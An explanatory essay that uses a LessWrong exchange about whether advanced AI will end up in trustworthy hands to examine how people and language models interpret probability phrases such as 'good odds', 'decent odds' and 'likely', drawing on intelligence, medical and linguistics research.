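# "Good" and "decent" odds of advanced AI ending up in trustworthy hands, and how probability estimates are read in debate

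## The exchange about "good" and "decent" odds

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often use probability phrases, such as "likely", "a good chance" or "decent odds", to say how likely they think an outcome is without giving a number. Two people can use the same phrase for different probabilities, or different phrases for the same probability, without noticing. The problem is worse when the event is also vague, as "advanced AI ending up in trustworthy hands" is.

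One small example comes from LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write. Seth Herd, who spent two decades researching cognitive psychology and neuroscience before turning to AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that fit with ours, was discussing with another user who would end up controlling the first very capable AI systems. Near the end of a long reply, he noted that the other user had described him as arguing for "good odds", when he had written "decent odds". He added, "We may be in agreement on the odds", although neither of them had given a number.

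### From value drift to the holders of power

The discussion took place under a question, *How can we prevent AGI value drift?*, which was on the site by 21 November 2024. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. LessWrong contributors define value drift, in the forum's entry *Value Drift*, as the gradual change of a person's or an AI system's goals, often in ways nobody intended. The questioner argued that natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet people now pursue many other things and birth rates are at a record low. The questioner then asked what would keep the first AGI, if it starts out with the goals we want, from drifting away from them or building a successor that does.

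Herd was almost certainly answering the questioner, who had thanked him and a user called Noosphere89 for prompting the discussion. Herd's first comment also mentions an earlier thread where "you first asked this question". A user named Dakara made the last edit to the *Value Drift* entry on 20 November 2024. The matching subject and date suggest, but don't prove, that Dakara was the questioner.

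Herd replied that he no longer worries much about drift. Drift would spoil an attempt to give an AI values so accurate that we would be happy to let it act on them alone, but he doesn't expect anyone to try this, because it looks too hard to him. He expects developers to make their first AGIs follow instructions. Such AI is intent-aligned, meaning that it does what the person or group in charge of it wants, whatever that is. In his 2024 post *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, Herd had called this "personal intent alignment" and described such a system's goal as a pointer to someone else's goals. For him, its great advantage is that people can correct it. They can tell it to shut down, or revise an instruction once they see that the system would interpret it in a way they dislike. Later they could use it to help work out full value alignment, including the problem of drift.

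But a system that follows instructions is only as good as the people who instruct it. Herd acknowledged that the plan assumes the people in charge are ethical enough to give up control of the future once better hands are available, which he called "a big if".

The questioner asked whether a single group with AGI would be even harder to dislodge than several, since it would have no rivals to fear. Herd thought one questionable group with enormous power was much better than many, provided that attacking is easier than defending (which he believes), because each extra group is another chance that someone misuses the power. The questioner came to agree and called the plan one of the clearest they had seen. They said all the steps seemed "decently likely to happen, except maybe for one", which was getting AGI into trustworthy hands. They were not sure that Herd's argument for "good odds" of this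 worked.

The questioner quoted a few lines of Herd's earlier post to show which argument they meant. Herd had written the post after hearing an interview with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He wrote that the interview had lowered his odds of getting AGI into "a trustworthy-enough power structure", but that there was still "a decent chance", because half of the world, and the half that leads the race to AGI, has done very well with centralized power for a couple of centuries.

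The quotation stopped there. In the next sentence of *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, Herd wrote that this "sounds like decent odds" if one is willing to race for AGI in the style of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had urged the United States to win that race. He then added, "But not as good as I'd like." The questioner's quotation therefore left out the first use of "decent odds", the condition attached to it and the reservation after it. The questioner did quote "a decent chance" but still wrote "good", which looks like ordinary loose paraphrase. Nothing suggests that they meant to raise the estimate.

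The questioner had two objections to the argument from history. First, the West's success is poor evidence for centralized power, because power in the West is fairly decentralized. A bill, for example, can fail at any of several stages. Second, democracies still elect selfish and power-hungry people, even though elections exist largely to prevent that.

A commenter on *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* had already made a sharper version of the point about decentralization. The commenter argued that Western government works because rules and many other players constrain its formal center. An artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would remove those constraints if it carried out one person's intent. Then "you're trusting that person", whatever structure they nominally belong to. Herd described ASI in the same comments as something smart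 enough to quickly invent technologies that are difficult to anticipate.

### Herd's reply

Herd opened by wishing the odds were better. His limited optimism came from setting a low bar. The hands "just need to be decent", meaning that the holder of power has more empathy than sadism. He hoped that about 90 to 99% of humanity would eventually make the world vastly better if they had their own AGI, because doing so would require almost no sacrifice.

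That range, the only figure in the exchange, is a hoped-for share of people. It is easy to misread as the chance of AGI landing in decent hands, but the two would be equal only if the people who hold power were a random sample of humanity. Herd had written in his earlier post that power seems to select for sociopathy.

He also had doubts. He had looked a little at rulers who were born into power and ran little risk of losing it, and found a disturbing number of them callous, usually with advisers who kept them focused on a small elite. He thought the comparison was imperfect, because a ruler with a superintelligence could help the masses and still pursue all his own schemes. He was more pessimistic than the questioner about executive power. He expected AGI to come under executive authority, as armies do, which would give a US president (and anyone in a similar role elsewhere) near-total power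 and an easy route from democracy to dictatorship. He also agreed that voters keep choosing selfish and power-hungry people, and suspected that some of them don't meet even his low bar.

He commented on the words "good" and "decent" only after responding to the questioner's objections. He fully accepted the objection about elections, and he made the one about decentralization more worrying by arguing that the checks the questioner credited for the West's success would not bind a president who had AGI. A reader who had not seen the earlier post might well think he was more pessimistic than the questioner.

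### Credence, odds and conditional estimates

A credence is how strongly a person believes something, given as a probability from 0 to 1. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A credence of 0.75 therefore corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Bookmakers usually quote the ratio the other way round, as odds against. If a bookmaker offers 3 to 1 on a horse, a gambler who gives the horse a 25% chance expects to break even. A $1,000 bet would win $3,000 a quarter of the time and lose $1,000 the rest of the time.

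In ordinary speech "odds" usually means chance, and Herd used it that way here. He wrote "a decent chance" and "decent odds" within a few lines of each other about the same prospect. If he and the questioner disagreed, their disagreement did not depend on the technical sense of "odds" as a ratio.

The ratio is still useful because it shows differences that are hard to see in percentages. Updating a credence on new evidence means multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by the same amount whatever the starting estimate. The last column of the table assumes evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which adds about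 1.39 to the log-odds in every row.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (natural logarithm) | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 80% |
| 70% | 7:3 | 0.85 | 90.3% |
| 90% | 9:1 | 2.20 | 97.3% |
| 99% | 99:1 | 4.60 | 99.7% |

Evidence that moves someone from 50% to 80% would move someone at 99% by less than one percentage point. It also takes slightly more evidence to get from 90% to 99% than from 50% to 90%. Two people at 90% and 99% might both say the odds are very good, but the one at 90% thinks failure is ten times as likely.

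A conditional estimate is a probability that assumes something else has already happened. The usual notation puts the assumption after a vertical bar, read as "given". *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the estimate P(misalignment x-risk | intent-aligned AGI), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future. It claims that this probability is far higher than the corresponding one for an AGI that follows democratically determined values. Someone could accept that comparison without having a view on whether anybody will manage to build either kind of system.

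Herd's "decent odds" were conditional in the same way. The thing to be placed in trustworthy hands was an AGI that already did what its holders wanted. The chance that the plan gets through both steps is a product:

P(aligned and in trustworthy hands) = P(aligned) × P(in trustworthy hands | aligned)

If each step has a 70% chance, the product is 49%. A person could sincerely say that each step has decent odds and also believe that the two together are slightly less likely than not.

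This also makes it hard to infer the missing number from Herd's other writing. His LessWrong profile gives his p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, as "in the 50% range". If survival required both steps, a 50% chance of survival would put each step's probability at 50% or more, since a product of probabilities cannot exceed either of them. But Herd doesn't think survival requires trustworthy hands. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he suspected that even a dictator would eventually share the wealth, unless the dictator was both strongly sociopathic and sadistic. Herd's p(doom) therefore sets no lower bound on the probability of the second step.

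### What the exchange leaves open

Herd guessed that he and the questioner held the same credence and used different words for it. The paraphrase was casual enough that both might have said 60% if asked. But "good odds" was the questioner's description of Herd's view, and the questioner never stated their own. Changing "good" to "decent" corrects the record of what Herd believed. It brings the two into agreement only if the questioner objected that the estimate was too high and would have accepted a slightly lower one.

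The word "decent" is itself some evidence against this. The questioner had called the steps of the plan "decently likely", except maybe for this one. If that means about the same as "decent odds", the questioner was inclined to think trustworthy hands less likely than Herd did, with credences of, say, 35% and 60%. The questioner also called this step the biggest bottleneck of the entire plan. These remarks are hedged with "maybe" and "I am not sure", and the questioner admitted that they might have misunderstood. One can also doubt an argument without doubting its conclusion. Still, on the text alone, a real difference in credence seems somewhat more likely than Herd's guess.

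Alternatively, they may have had different events in mind, in which case we learn little by comparing their credences. Herd's post was about a "trustworthy-enough power structure". The questioner wrote of trustworthy hands and safe hands, and wanted to prevent "totalitarian misuse". In his reply, Herd asked only for decent hands. A president might use AGI to end elections and rule for life but, out of ordinary goodwill, make everybody rich and healthy. That outcome would meet Herd's standard, but the questioner would presumably consider it a failure, and a fairly central one.

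If every outcome that meets a strict standard also meets a looser one, the strict standard cannot be more likely to be met. So Herd and the questioner could sound far apart without disagreeing. Herd might have given 80% to decent hands and 40% to a power structure that stays accountable, while the questioner also gave the accountable structure 40% and had never considered the odds of decent hands.

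The events could also differ in length, since AGI might start out in trustworthy hands but not stay in them for as long as needed. Herd had written that a democracy in control of AGI "only needs to fail once" for a self-appointed emperor to hold power forever. He had also written that the democracy need not last forever, just until people had reflected for long enough and completed an acceptable value alignment. His "decent odds" came with a condition about being willing to race, which the questioner did not quote.

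More than one of these explanations can be true, since people with different events in mind may also disagree about how likely each event is. If the two people in the exchange differed only in vocabulary, asking both for a percentage would have shown this at once. If they were thinking of different events, asking could have made the confusion worse, because both might have answered "60%" and thought they agreed.

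## What numbers people attach to probability words

### Kent and "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which wrote forecasts for senior US officials, judged an attack on Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, what odds the office meant by the phrase. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he told the chairman his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

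Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest odds anyone gave for an attack were about 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20, even though the members had gone over the text together and believed they agreed on it. That troubled Kent more than the chairman's misreading did. The office had already produced 28 other estimates, and he wondered how many of them hid the same disagreement.

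Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to give the words fixed meanings. They began by attaching numbers to 11 phrases, but gave up because the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify or a reader could absorb. They then started from the numbers instead and used only five steps.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
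| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's ranges have small gaps between them, so an analyst who puts the chance of something at 15% has no phrase for it. Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events they could not give odds for, and never to put an adjective in front of it. This would have ruled out both "serious possibility" and "good possibility".

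Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at his scale. Others, whom he called the "poets", argued that he was giving ordinary language a false precision, and that a writer on such matters can only hope to convey a general meaning. Kent disliked this view but conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers. Such readers will go by their own sense of the words, however strictly an analyst keeps to the definitions. A later survey of 23 NATO officers supports this. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* reports that the officers knew Kent's scale but did not follow it when they put numbers on the phrases.

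### Wark's survey of analysts and policy officers

Kent had found out what a handful of people meant by one phrase. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, printed directly after Kent's article, reported questionnaire answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts worked at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The policy officers, who answered a shorter version, worked at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

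Wark's questionnaire listed 41 expressions without context. For each, respondents marked the chances out of 100 that it conveyed, in steps of ten, or marked "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. In another part, they judged 17 sentences from real intelligence documents, in which Wark had changed the names of people and countries. He also asked about nine words for amounts, such as "several" and "considerable".

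He counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents answered within 10 points of the most common answer. He treated an expression as indefinable if it had no consensus and at least 20% of respondents marked it "Not Applicable".

Respondents reached a consensus on 16 of the 41 expressions, did not reach one on 17, and rejected the other eight. The table gives some of the results, with the share of answers within 10 points in brackets.

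| Expression | Analysts' commonest answer | Policy officers' commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 (99%) | 90 (94%) |
| Probably | 75 (90%) | 70 (86%) |
| Good chance | 70 (81%) | 70 (81%) |
| Better than even chance | 60 (78%) | 60 (87%) |
| Possibly | 50 (53%) | 50 (51%) |
| Serious possibility | 60 (49%) | 70 (55%) |

Wark therefore defined "good chance" as 60 to 80 chances out of 100, the same range he gave "probably" and "likely". When analysts read the wording in a sentence, as "We believe the chances are good that", their most common answer was again 70, and 86% of them answered within 10 points of that. This is probably the most direct evidence available of how an informed reader would interpret the questioner's "good odds".

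Analysts disagreed widely about what "serious possibility" meant, as Kent might have feared. Their answers had two peaks, and most fell between 25 and 95. Policy officers gave lower figures than analysts overall. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80, for instance, compared with 90 for analysts. But the two groups had the same most common answer for "good chance", and policy officers had a higher one for "serious possibility".

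Wark found that 81% of respondents put "good chance" between 60% and 80%. In a conversation, it matters more how often both people mean something in that range. If we pick two respondents at random, the chance that both do is about 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%. In about a third of pairs, then, at least one person would mean something outside the range. Even two people inside it can be 20 points apart.

Wark cautioned that supervisors or office mates may have influenced some answers, since he could not control how people filled in the survey. He also noted that the consensus among analysts as a whole did not hold in every office. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, but Wark suspected that many people who disliked the idea had not replied.

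### Best numbers, ranges and curves

Wark got his range of "60 to 80" for "good chance" by asking each person for a single number and adding 10 points on either side of the most common answer, 70. The range therefore doesn't show that people would accept "good chance" as a description of a 60% chance. Someone who would never use the phrase below 70%, and someone who would use it for anything above 50%, could both have marked 70.

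In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) measured 18 expressions in three ways. They asked people for the single number that best represented each expression, and for the range of numbers that did. They also gave people probabilities from 5% to 95%, in steps of five percentage points, and asked which expressions would be appropriate for each. The methods gave very similar results.

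From ranges, a researcher can draw a curve that shows how well a phrase fits each probability. Psychologists call this a membership function. It runs from 0, where the phrase does not fit at all, to 1, where it fits perfectly. For a group of people, a simple version is:

fit of a phrase at probability p = (people whose range includes p) / (people asked)

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used ranges from 924 participants to build membership functions for seven phrases. A membership function is a curve that shows, for each probability, the share of ranges that include it. If ten people give a range for "likely", and all ten ranges include 70%, six include 60% and one includes 45%, the curve is at 1 for 70%, 0.6 for 60% and 0.1 for 45%. They took the peak of each curve as the phrase's most typical value.

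Unlike a single best number for each phrase, curves can show that two phrases with different peaks both fit some probability between those peaks. Someone whose credence lies there could sincerely write either phrase, and would see no harm in replacing one with the other. The questioner may have done this in writing "good" where Herd wrote "decent".

The curve of numbers that a group attaches to a phrase can be wide for two reasons. Each person may use the phrase loosely, in which case the width does little harm, since people will accept each other's usage. Or each person may use it for a narrow range of probabilities that differs from other people's, and then they will misunderstand each other without knowing it. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, summarize earlier research as showing that individuals use these phrases consistently, but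 that the meanings vary a lot from person to person.

### Averages across many studies

Most of this variation disappears when answers are averaged. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, even though the questions and instructions differed. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

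Vogel and colleagues later pooled 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, which gave them 35 expressions with at least four measurements each. For 29 of the 35, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Different groups seem to agree more on the order of the expressions than on the numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them quite different values.

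Surveys in medicine show the same mixture. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986) surveyed doctors, medical students and other professionals about 12 expressions for how likely a symptom was in a patient. The three groups' medians were almost identical. Respondents in an earlier study had ranked seven of the expressions in the same order but given them different numbers. Among the public, the differences can be large. A review of 33 studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021), found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% in one study to 21% in another, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. Some of this variation must come from context, which can shift even experts far from the usual reading. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional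 avalanche forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less.

Mosteller and Youtz also proposed that a modifier such as "very" roughly halves the distance between a phrase and the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%. If reliable, this rule would help estimate phrases that nobody has measured. It works well for "likely" in the newer data described in the next paragraphs. "Likely" averaged 72.6% there, so the rule predicts 86.3% for "highly likely", which averaged 85.3%. But "very good chance" averaged only 79.2%. Working backwards from that figure, the rule would put "good chance" at about 58%, well below the 70% that Wark's respondents usually gave. Mosteller and Youtz had noted that "very" still needed to be tested with "chance".

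### The CAPphrase data

The largest open collection of such judgments comes from Adam Kucharski's online quiz, published as *CAPphrase* (2026). Participants first saw ten pairs of phrases and chose the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. They then gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, in random order. Sean Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analyzed the release of March 10, 2026, which covers 5,174 people. The right-hand column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

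| Phrase | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Better than even | 60% | 51–65% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

At least four in five people put "about even" at exactly 50%. "Better than even" and "realistic possibility" both have a median of 60%, but the middle 80% of answers spans 14 percentage points for "better than even" and 55 for "realistic possibility". The standard deviation for "realistic possibility" was 20.5 points, about twice that for "likely". Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that "realistic possibility" has an official British definition of 40 to 50%, which is entirely below that median.

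Surveys support Kent's objection to adjectives before "possibility". Wark's analysts could not agree on what "serious possibility" meant. In a 2018 survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, which Jason Collins describes in *Words of estimative probability*, 90% of the answers for "real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%, compared with 55% to 90% for "likely". People also disagree about "realistic possibility". They agree much more about phrases built on "chance", which is mildly encouraging for "good odds" and "decent odds", since "odds" is a near synonym of "chance".

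Kucharski also found that people favor round numbers. More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in five, and one participant in five rounded every answer. Someone who feels one phrase is slightly stronger than another will often give both the same number.

Herd in effect made the same kind of pairwise choice as the participants when he pointed out the difference between "good" and "decent" without putting a number on either. Participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was stronger, and the median probability was 40% for both, so neither seems reliably stronger.

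People also contradicted themselves. Kucharski compared each person's choices with the numbers they later gave, and he repeated one pair at the end of the round with the order reversed. He plots both kinds of contradiction for each phrase but gives no overall rate. A contradiction doesn't always mean that a person's understanding of the phrases is unstable, because the quiz asked people to choose one phrase from every pair even if they thought the two meant the same. Someone who picks "likely" over "probable" at the start and "probable" at the end may be guessing between synonyms.

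The participants were volunteers. Most spoke English as their first language, about two-thirds were from the United Kingdom or the United States, and they were more educated than the public. The data are therefore a poor guide to how people in general read these phrases, but perhaps a decent guide to how LessWrong users read them. Nationality made little difference. For the same phrase, Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times Britons'.

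### The missing figure for "decent"

No survey seems to have measured "decent chance" or "decent odds". "Decent" appears in none of Wark's 41 expressions, Kucharski's 19 or the 35 that Vogel and colleagues pooled. The longest list is a table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) of 115 expressions taken from older studies of people, and it doesn't include "decent" either.

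That table does include several phrases that one might offer as a paraphrase of "decent chance". The values are averages.

| Phrase | Average reading | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Good chance | 72.4% | 858 |
| Pretty good chance | 67.0% | 188 |
| Reasonable chance | 61.5% | 27 |
| Fair chance | 51.0% | 188 |

The survey figures for paraphrases of "decent" range from 51% to 67%, so the estimate depends on which synonym is used. The figures also come from different groups of people, and the one for "reasonable chance" is based on only 27 ratings. Putting "decent odds" at about 60% because it is in the middle would still be a guess.

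According to a story retold in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, an adviser wrote that the 1961 plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success, and later said he had meant 25%. President Kennedy took the words as more favorable than that and approved the invasion, which failed. If he read them as the average person in the table does, he thought success was about twice as likely as his adviser did.

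So the evidence supports a rough number for the questioner's "good" odds but none for Herd's "decent" odds. Even the number for "good odds" is inferred from similar phrases, since the surveys measured "good chance" and "chances are good".

### How far people expect others to differ

Varied readings would do less damage if people expected them, because a reader who knows that "likely" might mean anything from 55% to 90% can ask what the writer meant. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, found that doctors underestimated how much their colleagues' readings varied. For each of 14 phrases, doctors gave a range that they thought would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65%.

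Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) ran a similar test on auditors, who also have professional reasons to care about such words. For 23 phrases, the ranges that should have contained 90% of the individual estimates contained 56% on average.

These errors all run in the same direction, and they help explain how Kent's board could approve a sentence without anyone asking what it meant. People who believe that nearly everyone shares their reading have no reason to check it. Herd noticed the change from "decent" to "good" only because there were two words to compare. If the questioner had copied "decent odds" accurately but read it as 40%, neither of them could have spotted the misunderstanding from the text.

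### How language models read the same phrases

People increasingly encounter these phrases in chatbot-written text, and in 2026 several groups studied whether language models use them as people do. In a study in *NPJ Complexity*, Mayank Kejriwal and his colleagues compared the percentages that people and models attach to words such as "maybe", "probably" and "almost certain". The percentages often differed, as one of the researchers explained in Fortune (2026). The main result, reported in USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), is that "likely" corresponds to 80% for chatbots and 65% for people.

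The size of this gap depends on which people we ask. The average of older studies in the table by Duan and colleagues is also about 65%, but Wark's analysts most often said 70%, and the CAPphrase median is 75%. A chatbot's figure of 80% is only five points above that median, a smaller difference than between many pairs of human readers.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested more models and found a closer match. They gave 11 expressions to 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open ones, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression. They compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was over "possible", which the models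 put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. Human estimates vary between studies, though, and Wark's respondents most often put "possibly" at 50.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. As a result, the models' values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to almost 96, compared with 85 for people. The sum would be 100 if the two words were symmetric around 50. Petridis and colleagues warn that a person who reads "side effects are unlikely" in a model's answer may infer a lower risk than the model attaches to the word. They found only weak evidence that the upward shift is larger for negative words than for positive ones.

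They also tested whether each model is consistent, roughly as Kucharski did with people. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase represents. The error is the distance between the two numbers. Some error is unavoidable, because there are fewer phrases than numbers. If the phrases represent k evenly spaced values, even a perfectly consistent model has an average error of 25/k points, so the average error for a five-step vocabulary like Kent's is at least 5 points.

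GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Some small models did far worse. Four of the 19 models had average errors above 25 points, the error a model would get by always answering 50. For one of those four, Mistral-7B, the match between the two numbers was indistinguishable from chance.

Duan and colleagues got a more alarming result, but they measured how GPT-4o uses its phrases rather than asking what they mean. They had it answer science questions using uncertainty phrases, then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values would predict which answers were right. "Almost certain" came out at 0.68, against 0.92 for people; "very likely" at 0.36, against 0.85; and "likely" at 0. A low value means roughly that the phrase was a poor sign of a correct answer, not that GPT-4o takes "likely" to mean "impossible". Values for rarely used phrases can also be unstable.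 Petridis and colleagues tested GPT-4o along with other models, and it converted numbers to phrases and back with an average error of 7 points. A model can evidently understand "very likely" sensibly and still attach it to the wrong answers.

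## What "good" and "decent" say beyond a number

Surveys of probability phrases treat each phrase as a stand-in for a number. That works fairly well for "likely" but less well for "good odds", because "good" expresses approval. A person who calls the odds good is judging them good enough by some standard, which depends on what is at stake and what would happen otherwise.

### Good by what standard?

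Linguists call adjectives such as "tall" and "good" gradable, because a thing can be more or less tall, or more or less good. Christopher Kennedy (2007), in *Vagueness and Grammar*, developed a widely used account of them. A gradable adjective gives each thing a degree on a scale, and the plain adjective applies if that degree reaches a standard:

"x is tall" is true in a context if height of x ≥ standard for that context

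Some adjectives have a standard built into their scale. A rod, for example, is straight if it has no bend at all. "Tall" has no such cut-off, so its standard depends on context, and a tall jockey can be shorter than a short basketball player. "Good" depends on context in the same way, but people can also disagree about what makes a thing good.

Daniel Lassiter argues in *Graded Modality* (2017) that probability words work in much the same way. We say "very likely" and "more likely than" just as we say "very tall" and "taller than". On his account, an event is likely if its probability exceeds a standard set partly by context.

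*The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) describes an experiment in which people imagined holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle, a 24% chance of winning. In one version, five other players held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other, one player held 52 and the other four shared the remaining 15. People felt more confident of winning in the first version, where they held the most tickets, although their chance was the same in both. Similarly, a 40% chance that advanced AI ends up in trustworthy hands may sound good to someone who pictures a dozen possible holders of power, and poor to someone who thinks of "untrustworthy hands" as a single outcome at 60%.

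Whether odds are good also depends on the stakes and the alternative. A 30% chance of winning $1,000 with a $10 ticket is very good, because the buyer would break even at 1%. A 30% chance of surviving an operation is hardly good if the patient could live for decades without it, but it might well count as good if the patient would otherwise die within weeks. Gamblers also use "good odds" to mean a generous payout, which a bookmaker may offer on a horse that is unlikely to win.

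Wark's analysts read "good chance" in much the same way with and without a surrounding sentence, so readers of political forecasts seem to share a default standard when the writer gives no other. But the default can be far off in a specialist field. In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed calling any medical risk above 1% "high", which makes sense relative to the other risks that patients run. Berry and colleagues (2004) found that students, and even doctors, took "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50%.

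An adjective still affects how people judge a risk when they also see the number. Olchowska-Kotala (2019) told people that a medical procedure led to complications in 2 patients out of 1,000. They found this worse when she called it a high risk than when she called it a low one.

Herd gave part of his standard in his original post, where he called the odds decent for someone willing to race for AGI. Whether a 60% chance of AGI ending up in trustworthy hands is good enough to justify racing depends on what one expects to happen without a race. Someone who expects a hostile government to get AGI first might call 60% good, while someone who believes a slower international project could work might call racing at those odds reckless. So the questioner could have shared Herd's probability estimate and still objected to the word "good" because they had a better alternative in mind.

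### Is "decent" weaker than "good"?

Herd pointed out that he had written "decent", which he took to be weaker than "good". Most English speakers would probably agree, but it is less clear how much a reader can infer from his choice of word.

The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs. If a teacher says that some of the students passed, we assume that some failed, since otherwise she would have said "all". This inference, that a speaker who chose a weaker word was not willing to use a stronger one, is called a scalar implicature. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "The movie is good", which implies that the movie is not excellent.

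For Herd, the argument would be that "good" is higher than "decent" on the same scale, and he could have written "good" just as easily. He wrote "decent", so by this reasoning he thought the odds fell short of good.

Putting "maybe even" between two words tests whether they share a scale and which is higher. "The odds are decent, maybe even good" sounds natural, but "the odds are good, maybe even decent" sounds odd, which puts "good" above "decent." *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) gives an example of a likelihood scale in which "certain" is above "likely" in the same way.

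But "decent" can also mean "adequate for the purpose". Decent hiking boots are good enough for a hike, and may be excellent. In this sense, decent odds are high enough to act on, and may be much higher. This reading fits Herd's sentence, because he called the odds decent for a particular purpose, racing. He added that they were not as good as he would like, so readers of the whole passage didn't need to infer his reservations from "decent". Even then, odds can be good without being as good as one would like, particularly when the future of humanity depends on them.

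A reader who concludes that Herd thought the odds weren't good, because he wasn't willing to write "good", is also assuming that he knew whether they were. Someone who has checked only half of a report and says that some of the figures are right doesn't imply that the rest are wrong. Herd may have had no settled view either way, and "decent" would then have been the most he was prepared to say.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that Herd chose between "good" and "decent". He seems fond of "decent", which he used for the chance, the odds and the hands, and the questioner wrote "decently likely". If Herd used the word out of habit, it tells us little about the adjectives he left out. He did notice the substitution later, so the difference mattered to him on rereading, but that doesn't show he weighed the words when he wrote the post.

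Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks Herd's credence is either 55% or 75%, and considers the two equally plausible. A careful writer would choose "decent" over "good" 80% of the time at a credence of 55%, and 20% of the time at 75%. A careless writer picks either word half the time whatever the credence. The likelihood ratio in favor of 55%, once the reader sees "decent", is:

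- careful writer: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4
- careless writer: 0.50 / 0.50 = 1
- writer equally likely to be careful or careless: 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.9

The reader who is sure that Herd is careful becomes 80% confident in the lower figure, while the reader who isn't sure reaches only 65%.

Experiments also give reason to expect a weak inference here. In *Scalar Diversity*, Van Tiel and colleagues (2016) gave people statements containing the weaker word of a pair and asked whether the speaker thought the stronger one was false. Across 43 pairs, the share who drew the inference ranged from 4% to 100%. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) describes later studies that found similar variation. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but other weak words rarely lead people to infer that the stronger word is false.

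Van Tiel and colleagues found more implicatures when the two words were far apart in meaning, and when the stronger one marked the end of its scale, as "all" does. "Decent" and "good" are close in meaning, and "good" is nowhere near the end of its scale. If the pattern holds for this pair, which no experiment seems to have tested, "decent" is a rather poor clue that Herd thought the odds were less than good.

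### Phrases that draw attention to success or failure

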